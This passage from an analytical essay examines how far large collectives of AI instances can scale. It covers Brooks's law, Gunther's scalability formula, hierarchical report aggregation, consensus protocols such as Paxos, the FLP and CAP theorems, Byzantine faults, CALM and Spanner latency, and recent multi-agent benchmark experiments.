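Some parts of strategy, such as assessing possible plans, suit a large collective well. If a company entering a new market has to make five decisions with ten options each, there are 100,000 possible plans, and a separate instance could assess each one. But the benefit grows slowly with the number of plans assessed. If plan quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 plans is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical plan, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. Errors in the assessments reduce the benefit further, since the plan that looks best may be the one the instances have overrated most.

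Carrying out a plan is harder to divide because its parts have to be consistent. If five groups in a company each make the choice that looks best to them, the company might end up with a low price, an expensive design and a factory too small for a mass market. Kamps and Pólos note that Thompson's examples of work that depends crucially on feedback from its own actions include military combat teams. Kim and co-authors found a related contrast between financial analysis and sequential planning in experiments with AI agents.

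Feedback can take a long time to arrive. Suppose a negotiation has six rounds. A single instance needs 30 days to work out each offer, and the other side takes 30 days to answer, so the negotiation lasts 360 days. Even if a million instances divided the thinking so well that it took no time, the negotiation would still last 180 days.

Even if the work on each offer can't be divided, the collective can prepare while it waits. If there are ten possible answers in each round, ten instances can each prepare the next offer for one of them. Only the first offer then causes a delay, and the negotiation takes 210 days. A million instances would save no more time than ten unless there were many more possible answers to prepare for. They also wouldn't help much if the other side did something nobody had thought of.

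### Could better planners make more work separable?

Able planners can redesign a task so that more of it can be divided. The Linux kernel was one giant task for Carlini's instances until he thought of using GCC. A large collective gains more from such a redesign than a small team. Suppose a job would take one worker 1,000 days, and 100 days of that work can't be divided. If five days of redesign made 90 of those 100 days divisible, two workers would finish in 510 days instead of 550, and a million would finish in about 15 days instead of 100.

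The redesign takes a third of those 15 days, and more instances may not make it faster. It also requires knowing which parts affect each other, which designers may not learn until they have built something. Carlini could test any selection of files because GCC compiled the others correctly. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would have no existing compiler to use this way.

Separating tasks can also limit what the collective can achieve. Dai's fallback of independent divisions avoids much of the coordination by giving up most joint action. That may work well for a company selling unrelated products but badly for one whose products have to work together.

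Some delays are outside the planner's control, such as the time a negotiating partner takes to reply or a crop takes to grow. A planner could replace a year-long field trial with an hour-long simulation only if it already had good evidence that the simulation was accurate, and getting that evidence might require a field trial.

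## How fast do communication costs grow?

While managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, Fred Brooks added programmers to a project that had fallen behind, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. In his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". This is now known as Brooks's law, though Brooks called it an "outrageous oversimplification".

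One reason for Brooks's law is that new programmers take time to become productive, and colleagues have to stop work to teach them. Copying an AI instance largely avoids both problems. Another reason is that larger groups have to communicate more. Each of n workers could talk to n − 1 others, which counts each pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion.

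In most organisations, only a tiny share of these pairs communicate, and the same would have to be true of a very large collective. Suppose each of a million instances sent every other instance a message of 100 tokens. Each would have to read 100 million tokens, which is a hundred times the context window of Claude Opus 5.5. At $4 per million tokens, one round of messages would cost the collective $400 million. If each instance heard from only ten others, a round would cost $4,000.

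The working paper *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992) treats designing an organisation as deciding who may communicate with whom, and argues that restricting access to some people is an important way to save on communication. But such restrictions only help if the work can be done without the communication they prevent. Among a million instances answering separate enquiries, almost none of the 500 billion pairs need to communicate, but a great many might if the instances were all editing one document, because any edit could affect any other.

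### Gunther's scalability law

Computer engineers face the same problem when they add processors to a system. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analysed a formula he had proposed in the 1990s:

C(N) = N/(1 + s(N − 1) + kN(N − 1)).

C(N) is the output of N workers as a multiple of one worker's output. The constant s measures *contention*, the waiting when several workers need the same resource. The constant k measures the work of keeping workers' separate copies of changing information consistent with each other.

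If both constants are zero, N workers produce N times as much as one. Gunther's examples include database queries that only read data. If only s is above zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and output levels off at 1/s times that of one worker. If k is also above zero, output peaks and then falls as the group grows. Gunther reported that this often happens when workers change shared data, as in an online reservation system.

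The formula is easier to interpret as the time a job takes. If one worker needs time T and there is no contention, N workers need

T/N + kT(N − 1).

The first part is each worker's share of the job, and the second is the time each worker spends keeping up with colleagues. Suppose the job takes one worker 1,000 hours and k is 0.0001, so each worker spends six minutes keeping up with each colleague. Ten workers finish in 100.9 hours, and a hundred finish in 19.9. A thousand workers also need 100.9 hours, because each does one hour of the job and spends the other 99.9 hours keeping up with colleagues.

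Output peaks when N is the square root of (1 − s)/k. The table shows the peak for three values of k. Contention of 1% hardly changes the best number of workers, but greatly reduces their output.

| k | Best number of workers | Peak output if s = 0 | Peak output if s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | about 100 | 50 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 10,000 | 5,000 | 98 |
| 10⁻¹² | about 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100 |

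For output to keep rising until there are a million workers, k must therefore be about 10⁻¹². On a job that would take one worker a thousand years, each worker could then spend only 0.03 seconds on each colleague over the whole project. The million workers would finish in about 17.5 hours and spend half of that time communicating with each other.

According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), the k term reflects the idea that the work of administering a system grows with the square of its size. This makes sense if each worker must spend some minimum time on every colleague, however small that colleague's share of the job. But suppose each worker reads everything the others write, and the job produces the same amount of text however many workers share it. If the text from the 1,000-hour job takes ten hours to read, each worker spends close to ten hours reading, whether there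 are a hundred workers or a million. The group can then never be more than about 100 times as fast as one worker, but adding workers doesn't slow it down.

Engineers usually estimate s and k by fitting the formula to measurements of a real system. Gunther pointed out that the values reflect how that system is connected, so a k measured on a small team with no hierarchy may not apply to a large collective with many layers. He also showed that the formula corresponds to a queue in which all processors make their requests at the same moment. That is the worst case, and a system can exceed Amdahl's limit by spreading out its requests.

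### Combining reports in a tree

A hierarchy can gather information from everyone without connecting every pair of members. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to act on new information.

Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe the fastest hierarchy Radner found. In it, P managers choose the best of N proposals, and a manager takes one unit of time to read a proposal and compare it with the best so far.

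1. The managers divide the proposals equally, and each picks a favourite. This takes N/P units.
2. The managers pair up. One in each pair passes its favourite to the other, who takes one unit to compare it with their own.
3. The managers who received a proposal pair up again, and so on until only one is left. With step 2, this takes log₂ P units, because the number of managers still working halves each time.

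The total is N/P + log₂ P units of time. For 1,048,576 proposals, it comes to:

| Managers | Reading proposals | Combining favourites | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,034 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 524,288 | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

With one manager per proposal, choosing among about a thousand proposals takes 11 units of time, a million takes 21 and a billion takes 31. The delay grows with the logarithm of the organisation's size, and each manager except the last sends only one message. A flat hierarchy, in which one top manager reads every other manager's favourite, would take at least 2,048 units for the million proposals.

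A plan can spread just as quickly in the other direction. If every instance that has the plan passes it to one that doesn't, the number of instances with the plan doubles each round and reaches a million after 20 rounds. If each instance can send one part while receiving another, a good schedule can spread a plan in 100 parts in 119 rounds, compared with 2,000 if each part must reach everyone before the next is sent.

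Schulte and Grüner let managers sometimes prefer the worse of two proposals, and found that Radner's tree was more likely to choose the best proposal than either of two more regular hierarchies, whatever the error rate. If each comparison is wrong 1% of the time, the best of the 1,048,576 proposals has an 82% chance of being chosen in the tree with one manager per proposal, because it has to win only 20 comparisons. If one manager read all the proposals in turn, a proposal read early would have to win hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and the best proposal would have only about one chance in 10,000. Extra layers can therefore improve a decision, even though they cause control loss when they only pass on orders. But this calculation assumes that the managers make mistakes independently, which may not be true of copies.

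The tree also works only if managers can combine the items in any order and then work with the result alone. They can do this when adding up sales or finding the cheapest supplier, but not when checking whether the parts of a design fit together. In Carlini's compiler project, some files worked separately but failed together. If one manager reported that file A worked and another that file B worked, nobody higher up could tell from the reports that the two would fail together.

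### Old information and specialised readers

Even a delay that grows with the logarithm of size can matter when conditions change quickly. If sales figures become useless after 15 units of time, a tree can combine a thousand of them before then, but not a million.

Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied this problem for a firm that sets its output by estimating total demand from many sales offices. A large firm cannot avoid the delay by dividing itself into units that each work like a small firm. Each unit would forecast only its own demand, and combining the forecasts would take more time. If the units acted without combining their forecasts, they would in effect be separate firms. The same objection applies to Dai's fallback of independent divisions.

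However, delay does not always make large firms less efficient. These firms can combine recent figures from some offices with older figures from others. Information about one market may also help predict another, and random changes in different markets partly cancel out. Van Zandt and Radner found that size lowers average costs under some assumptions and raises them under others.

Van Zandt and Radner cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms, although faster information processing might be expected to make firms larger. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that the technology may speed up changes in each firm's competitive environment as well as its information processing. AI could have the same effect. A collective that combines reports ten times as fast gains little if its rivals also change their prices ten times as often.

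An organisation can reduce the time spent reading reports by sending each one to someone who specialises in that type of information. In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, first circulated as a 1992 working paper, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) assume that receivers need time to absorb what others send, and that they become faster by specialising. When the gain from specialising outweighs the time spent communicating, several people do better working together in one firm. In their model, efficient networks are centralised to some extent, and people delegate only when they are overloaded.

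An instance with fixed weights doesn't read faster with practice, but it can need shorter messages if it already has the right context. An instance with an engine's plans in its context may understand a 200-token note about a faulty valve, while another might also need to read 50,000 tokens of plans. If the second instance receives 100 such notes, each about a different engine, and has to read the plans for each one, it reads about 5 million tokens. Specialists that have already read the plans for their engines read only 20,000 tokens of notes in total.

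### How many reports can one instance combine?

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, studied how the limited context of each instance affects groups of AI agents. If an instance can read W tokens and each report has m tokens, it can combine at most W/m reports. This is its *fan-in*. For an instance that can read a million tokens, the limit depends on the length of the reports:

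| Tokens per report | Maximum fan-in | Layers needed to combine a million reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 6 |

In practice the limits are lower, because instructions take up some of the space. An instance may also overlook important points when its context is nearly full.

Liu and colleagues proved that, without a limit on context, an ideal decision-maker that read every report could do at least as well as any hierarchy. A summary can leave information out but can't add evidence that wasn't in the reports. In their theory, a hierarchy of instances is useful because one instance can't read everything.

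### When does a weak signal survive?

Each layer of summaries can lose information, but it also gives the collective a chance to compare reports and cancel out mistakes. To see which effect is stronger, Liu and colleagues analysed a tree in which every instance answers a yes-or-no question and each manager passes up the majority answer of the instances below it.

Suppose each manager has three subordinates who make mistakes independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

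p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is ½ + d, this equals ½ + 1.5d − 2d³. When d is small, the last term hardly matters, so a majority vote multiplies the advantage over guessing by about 1.5. For example, if each subordinate is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 51.5% of the time.

Now suppose the manager misreads each vote with probability e. This shrinks the advantage from d to (1 − 2e)d before the manager counts the votes. Liu and colleagues call 1 − 2e the *fidelity* of the message. Fidelity is 1 if the manager always reads votes correctly and 0 if its reading is no better than a coin toss. Each layer therefore multiplies a small advantage by about

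1.5 × fidelity.

The advantage grows only if fidelity is above 2/3, meaning managers misread fewer than one vote in six. At or below that level, each extra layer brings the answer closer to a coin toss. The table shows results for a tree with 531,441 instances at the bottom, each right 51% of the time, and 12 layers above them.

| Votes misread | Fidelity | Advantage multiplied per layer by | Accuracy after 12 layers | Accuracy after very many layers |
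|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.35 | 81% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 59% | 94% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50.3% | 50% |

In the last row, half a million instances do worse together than any one of them does alone. A single instance counting all 531,441 votes directly would get the right answer almost every time, even if it misread 20% of them. The tree loses information because each manager reduces three votes to one before passing anything on.

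Computers can copy a one-word answer between instances with almost no errors, so a misread vote in this model mainly represents a misunderstanding or an important detail missing from a summary. Sending the same unclear summary three times would not help much, but sending a longer one might. Liu and colleagues expect longer messages to have higher fidelity, though such messages take more work to write and read and reduce fan-in.

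The threshold of 2/3 applies only to managers with three subordinates. The same method gives a required fidelity of about 53% with five subordinates and 12% with 101. An instance that can read 101 reports at once can therefore combine even very unreliable ones, as long as their errors are independent.

Copies of one model are likely to share some errors. Liu and colleagues represent this by assuming that, with probability ρ, all of a manager's subordinates give the same answer, which may be wrong. When they do, a majority vote adds nothing. If ρ is 0.5, a manager with three subordinates needs a fidelity above 80%, rather than above 67%.

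Shared errors also limit the value of averaging numerical estimates, such as forecasts of a project's cost. If the correlation between any two instances' errors is 0.2, the average squared error of their combined estimate cannot fall below 20% of one instance's. Five instances with independent errors would reach that level, so a million copies with correlated errors would be no more accurate than those five. A collective could do better by giving its instances different evidence or methods, or by using several models.

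Even with perfect messages and independent errors, adding instances has diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues proved that in trees of this kind, the advantage over guessing grows no faster than the square root of the number of instances, so a hundred times as many instances multiply a small advantage by at most ten. A developer with a large budget should generally give one instance a hundred times as much computing time instead, if that would multiply its advantage by more than ten.

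The evidence for the theory is limited. Liu and colleagues tested it with computer-generated votes in trees where each manager had five subordinates and a fidelity of 0.6. The results closely matched their formula, including a sharp change near the predicted threshold. But the simulation used the theory's own assumptions, so it checks the mathematics but doesn't show how language models behave. Liu and colleagues argue that the main bottlenecks in the theory match published experiments on real agents, but caution that fidelity and shared errors can vary with the task, the instructions and the number of layers. Real instances can also send reasons and confidence levels with their votes, which may weaken the limits.

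### Exchanging internal representations

Copies of a model could lose less information by communicating without words. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and Patel expected copies to send each other these numbers directly. If a model uses 8,000 numbers per token and stores each in 16 bits, the list takes up 128,000 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes only 17 bits. The list won't contain 7,500 times as much useful information, but it may preserve doubts or alternatives that the sender would leave out of a written summary. The sender also saves the time needed to write the summary one token at a time.

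Copies have an advantage here because their internal numbers have the same meaning. Different models would need some form of translation.

AI providers already do something similar when they cache text. At Anthropic's prices, reusing cached text costs a twentieth as much as processing it again, but the text takes up just as much of the receiver's context. An instance also can't simply join what ten others have stored, because the numbers stored for each piece of text depend on the text before it.

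The receiver also has to work out how the new information affects its own task. If ten instances send incompatible designs for the same part, better messages make the disagreement clearer but don't settle it. Liu and colleagues note that richer messages can improve fidelity but typically increase coordination costs. Sharing internal states could make instances' errors more alike, since an instance that receives another's reasoning may adopt its mistakes. People would also find such messages harder to check than written ones.

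Direct exchange may still allow larger groups. If it compressed a 10,000-token report into the space of 1,000 tokens, an instance that can read a million tokens could combine 1,000 reports instead of 100, and a million reports would need two layers instead of three. But in Gunther's formula, the best group size grows only with the square root of the reduction in the work needed to keep each pair consistent. If direct exchange cut that work by a factor of 100, the best size would be ten times as large.

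## How much do distance and delay cost?

Messages between instances take time to arrive, whether they contain words or internal numbers. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, and the far side of the Earth is about 20,000 km away, so a question and its answer take at least 200 milliseconds (ms) to travel there and back. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip would still take 133 ms. Real cables rarely follow the shortest route, and the equipment along them adds more delay.

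The faster an instance works, the more it could have written during the wait:

| Distance | Shortest round trip in fibre | Tokens written at 100 a second | Tokens written at 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.01 ms | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 1 | 100 |
| 6,000 km | 60 ms | 6 | 600 |
| 20,000 km | 200 ms | 20 | 2,000 |

Suppose an instance repeatedly writes 1,000 tokens and then needs a quick answer from another instance on the far side of the world. At 100 tokens a second, it writes for 10 seconds and waits for 0.2 seconds, so it spends 2% of its time waiting. At 10,000 tokens a second, it writes for 0.1 seconds and still waits for 0.2 seconds, so it spends two thirds of its time waiting. It writes 100 times as fast but finishes the job only 34 times as fast. The other instance would have to be within 200 km to bring the waiting back down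 to 2%.

Chips don't have to sit idle during the wait, because they can run other instances. But the job still takes longer, and the rest of the collective carries on with old information. A million instances working at the faster speed would write a billion tokens in the time it takes a piece of news to cross the world.

### How several sites agree on one decision

Old information does the most damage when several sites can change the same thing. Suppose sites in London and Sydney both see that the collective has $1 million left, and each spends it. A system with strong *consistency* prevents this, because its copies of the data behave like a single copy that handles one request at a time. This usually requires *consensus*, meaning that the sites settle on the same value even if some of them fail. They don't have to agree that the value is a good one.

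If all five sites in a group had to approve every decision, one broken site could stop the work. Most systems therefore require only a majority, known as a *quorum*. A widely used method called Paxos works roughly like this:

1. A site that wants to lead picks a number higher than any it has seen, and asks the others to ignore leaders with lower numbers. It needs promises from three sites, including itself. Each of them also reports the latest proposal it has accepted, if any.
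2. If any of the three has accepted a proposal, the new leader must put forward the one with the highest number. Otherwise it can propose what it likes.
3. The leader sends its proposal to every site. The decision is final once three sites, including the leader, have accepted it.

Any two groups of three among five sites share at least one site. A new leader therefore always gets a reply from a site that accepted the earlier decision, and can't overturn it by accident.

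The first two steps are necessary only when the leader changes, so a normal decision takes one round trip. Suppose the round trips from the leader to the other four sites take 10, 30, 80 and 200 ms. The leader needs two votes besides its own, so it reaches a decision after 30 ms. A request from the farthest site takes 230 ms, because the request and the answer each add 100 ms of travel. If the two nearest sites fail, the leader needs 200 ms to reach a decision. If any three sites fail, the group can't decide anything new.

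Five sites can keep the record for a million instances, so the delay per decision doesn't have to grow with the collective, though the number of decisions may. If each decision takes 30 ms and depends on the one before, the sites can make only 33 a second, however many instances are waiting.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two famous impossibility theorems about agreement between distant computers depend on specific assumptions. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no consensus method can guarantee a decision if even one member may stop without warning. In their model, every message eventually arrives intact but may take any length of time. Members have no synchronised clocks, always react in the same way to the same messages, and can't tell a stopped member from a slow one.

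The first step of the proof shows that the starting votes can't always settle the outcome. Suppose three sites must choose 0 or 1, and a unanimous vote always wins. Changing one vote at a time takes the starting votes from 000 to 001, 011 and 111. If the votes alone settled the outcome, it would have to switch from 0 to 1 at one of these changes, say between 001 and 011, which differ only in the second site's vote. If that site stops before sending anything, the other two can't tell the cases apart, so they must decide the same way in both. In at least one of the cases, the outcome must therefore depend on which messages arrive first. Fischer and colleagues then showed that an unlucky series of delays can keep the sites from ever deciding.

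The theorem doesn't imply that sites will reach conflicting decisions or that endless delays are likely. Paxos never produces two final decisions, but it can stall if rival leaders keep interrupting each other. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result doesn't rule out practical solutions, which might assume realistic limits on delay or guarantee a decision only with probability 1.

The other theorem concerns networks that split into parts. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service can't guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions all at once, which became known as CAP. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved a precise version for a single piece of data that users can read and change:

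- *Consistency* means that any read that starts after a change has finished returns the new value or a later one.
- *Availability* means that every request to a working site eventually gets a response.
- *Partition tolerance* means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The proof starts with a network that loses every message between London and Sydney. A user changes a value on the London server, and availability requires that server to confirm the change. Another user then reads the value from the Sydney server, which must also respond. The update hasn't reached Sydney, so the server returns the old value, which breaks consistency. Clocks don't help, because the Sydney server still lacks the update.

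Clocks help when the network is working. If messages take at most 100 ms each way and processing takes at most 10 ms, a site that gets no reply within 210 ms can treat a message as lost. It can then give consistent answers as long as messages get through, and return possibly outdated ones only when they don't. Gilbert and Lynch showed that without clocks, a system can't guarantee both availability and consistency even while the network delivers every message, because a site can't tell a lost message from a late one.

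Brewer later wrote that the popular summary of CAP, "2 of 3", "was always misleading" because it oversimplified the tensions between the three properties. CAP also doesn't account for ordinary delay. Under Gilbert and Lynch's definition, a system that takes a year to respond still counts as available, but a worldwide collective has to wait for distant messages even if its network never fails.

### When some members may send false messages

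So far, we have assumed that a faulty site simply stops. But a hacked machine or a manipulated instance might report to London that a test passed and to Sydney that it failed. Computer scientists call this a *Byzantine* fault, and tolerating it takes more members than tolerating a site that stops.

Suppose a group has n members, of which up to f may be faulty. The faulty ones may never reply, so the group can't count on more than n − f votes. Any two sets of n − f members have at least n − 2f in common. If faulty members can only stop, one shared member is enough to carry a decision forward, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If they can lie, f of the shared members may be liars, so the two sets must share at least f + 1. This requires

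n ≥ 3f + 1.

Tolerating two faulty sites therefore takes seven sites instead of five, and five votes instead of three. If the two extra sites are 100 and 150 ms from the leader in the earlier example, a round of voting takes 100 ms instead of 30. The members must also check that the leader told them all the same thing. In a common design, every member sends a message to every other, which takes 42 messages per round for seven members and about a million for a thousand. Fewer members can be enough if messages carry unforgeable signatures and always arrive within a known time.

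Instances that share a goal have no reason to lie to each other, but they can still be hacked or deceived. Because copies tend to share errors, one misleading document may fool more than f of them, and the formula then gives no protection. Even when the formula holds, it protects only agreement, so the group may still agree on a wrong answer.

### Acting without waiting

A collective can avoid much of this delay by giving each site authority over part of a shared resource. Suppose five sites share a budget of $10 million and want to make 1,000 purchases. If the sites had to agree on the purchases one at a time, and each agreement took 200 ms, the delays would add up to 200 seconds. If each site instead gets $2 million to spend as it likes, the sites need to agree only once, at the start. But one site may then run out of money while another has some left.

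Sites can also act first and reconcile their records later. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein, 2019) describes how Amazon did this with shopping carts. Several servers each keep a copy of a customer's cart and may receive the customer's requests in different orders. If the customer only adds items, the servers can merge their copies by combining the lists. But a server might receive a deletion before the matching addition, so the servers keep deletions in a second list that also only grows, and subtract it from the first. Checkout is harder, because a server may not yet have received every change. One solution is for the customer's browser to send a list of all its earlier requests with the checkout, so that the server can wait for any it is missing.

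The CALM theorem establishes when this kind of design is possible. A program can produce consistent results without coordination if and only if it is *monotonic*, meaning new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. Here, coordination means checking that no other computer has relevant information. Computers running a monotonic program still exchange data, but they don't have to stop and wait for all the others.

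Hellerstein compares two similar tasks, deadlock detection and garbage collection. In a deadlock, several programs wait for each other in a circle, so none can continue. Once a computer has found such a circle, further information can't make it disappear, so the computer can report it at once. In garbage collection, a system deletes data that no program can reach. One computer may have no record of a route to a piece of data while another has one, so no computer can safely delete the data before hearing from all the others. Similarly, an instance that finds a real bug in a program can report it immediately, but an instance has to hear from all the testers before it can declare the program free of known bugs.

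Wording can also change how much coordination a task needs. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives the example of an election in which three voters choose between candidates A and B. After two votes for A, anyone can announce that A has won. After one vote for each candidate, anyone can announce that there is no winner yet, because a later result would add to that statement without contradicting it. But announcing "no winner" as the final result requires closing the polls first, a commitment everyone has to respect.

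The first proof of CALM covered only a restricted class of programs, and Hellerstein's 2026 paper extends it to many more. Neither gives a method for turning a task into a monotonic one, so a designer still has to find a monotonic version, if one exists. The gain in speed can be large. Hellerstein reports that some leading data stores spent 90% of their time waiting for coordination, while one designed to avoid it ran more than 100 times as fast.

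It is sometimes cheaper to apologise for a mistake than to coordinate to prevent it. An online shop may sell its last item twice because checking the stock before every sale would take too much integration between its systems. It can then send one customer an apology and a coupon. This works for a cheap item but not for an irreversible decision.

### Distance in a working database

Google's database Spanner combines several of these methods. It keeps copies of its data at several sites but behaves like a single machine. Google Cloud's *Instance configurations* states that Spanner's standard set-ups covering more than two regions have five voting copies, and that a change needs three votes, including one from the leader's region. The voting regions are generally less than 1,000 miles (1,600 km) apart. Light in fibre can travel 1,000 miles and back in 16 ms.

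Even the two versions that span three continents keep all five voters in the United States. Their copies in Europe and Taiwan can answer questions but don't vote, and Google Cloud notes that they don't slow down changes. A vote from Taiwan, about 12,000 km from the leader in Iowa, would take at least 120 ms. For the fastest reads far from the leader, Google recommends accepting data at least 15 seconds old. An AI instance that writes 10,000 tokens a second would produce 150,000 tokens in that time. Distant sites can get current data faster only if changes become slower.

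Customers far from the leader still notice the distance. Wayfair (2020), an online furniture retailer, compared Spanner with its own local database. Reads and writes on Spanner took twice as long in the best case, when the customer's computer was close to the leader, and up to 15 times as long in the worst case, when a computer in Frankfurt used a three-continent set-up.

Delay also depends on how many parts of a system must agree. In 2012, Google's advertising system kept two copies of its data on the west coast of the US and three on the east coast. On average, reading data took 8.7 ms, changing one section of the database took 72 ms, and changing several sections together took 103 ms. Some changes took much longer because they had to wait for other changes to finish with the same data. In a separate test, a change took 17 ms when it involved one group of voters, 43 ms with 50 groups, and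 151 ms with 200. A decision that many parts of an organisation must accept together can therefore be slow even when no single part is slow.

### Which decisions need worldwide agreement?

A worldwide collective can make most everyday decisions locally, and needs agreement mainly where two sites could make incompatible commitments:

| Decision | Need for worldwide agreement |
|---|---|
| Adding a discovery to a shared record | None, since sites can merge their records later |
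| Reporting a confirmed flaw in a plan | None, since further information won't remove the flaw |
| Declaring that no tester has found a flaw | Every tester must report first |
| Spending from a site's own allowance | None until the allowance runs out |
| Moving money between two sites | Only those two sites need to agree |
| Granting one customer exclusive rights | Needed, unless one site has sole authority to grant them |
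| Switching every site to a new rule at the same moment | Needed once, in advance |

In the last case, the sites can agree on a time to switch and then rely on their clocks. Spanner uses this method to change the structure of a database across thousands of servers.

Worldwide agreement also takes up little of a collective's time if it is rarely needed. One 200 ms decision a minute takes up 0.3% of the time.

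The delay matters much more for instances whose work constantly affects each other's. Suppose two instances are designing a wing and its engine over 10,000 rounds. In each round, they generate 1,000 tokens, then ask each other a question and wait for the answer. At 10,000 tokens a second, they would finish in about 17 minutes if they were 100 km apart, but would need 50 minutes from opposite sides of the world. Thompson's advice to put such work in small local groups would then apply to physical distance as well, even for software.

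## What happens when more agents are added today?

Most of the costs described so far were identified in theory, computer networks or human firms. Since late 2025, researchers have also measured what happens when they add AI agents to a team. Their controlled experiments use at most 100 agents, which run on models that newer ones have since surpassed. Companies have run larger teams, but have published less about how those teams compare with smaller ones.

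### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with small teams on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and organised the teams in four ways:

- *Independent* agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them.
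- In *centralised* teams, a lead agent handed out the work, checked the results and combined them.
- In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated with each other to reach a consensus.
- *Hybrid* teams had a lead agent as well as some direct discussion between the others.

Anthropic withdrew one model before the researchers could test it on two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. A single agent got the same instructions, tools and total compute as a whole team, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each agent in a team of three had about 1,600.

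| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Change with a centralised team | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (running computer systems) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
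| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The results mostly follow Thompson's distinction between pooled and sequential work. In Finance Agent, one agent could study news about regulation, another a company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, before the lead agent combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent asked to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting agent was necessary.

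Coordination also used up compute. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid one. Because total compute was fixed, every message left fewer tokens for the task. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing a fixed budget helps, but not what happens when a developer buys more compute to run more agents. If every agent kept a full budget, a team could let one of them do the whole task, so it need not do worse than a single agent, although the developer would still have to pay for the others.

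### How well does the formula fit?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373) among combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it. A formula using only capability, tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little, even though they raised the number of parameters from 4 to 20.

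The full formula also predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. It was better at ranking arrangements. Within the six benchmarks, it identified the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 54% for a formula based only on capability and 20% for random choice. A developer could use it to choose an arrangement for a familiar kind of task, but it is little help with unfamiliar work.

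The paper puts "error amplification" at 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

Kim and colleagues reported that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. They published a version of this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). If this pattern holds generally, better models will make teams less useful on any given task, but will also make harder tasks worth attempting.

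The evidence for the 45% threshold is mixed. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. But the interaction behind it was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Decentralised teams also did better than single agents on office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The biggest losses above the threshold were on PlanCraft, where the sequential nature of the tasks could also explain them.

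The main experiments used at most four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues estimated the total number of turns taken by a team of n agents as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Under the formula, doubling a large team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. A million agents would take about 60 billion turns, or 60,000 each, to do a task that takes one agent seven turns. But the formula comes from small teams that debate or report to a single lead, and it would not be sensible to run a million agents that way. If each agent sent one report to the agent above it in a hierarchy, the number of reports would grow only in proportion to team size.

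### When each agent has part of the data

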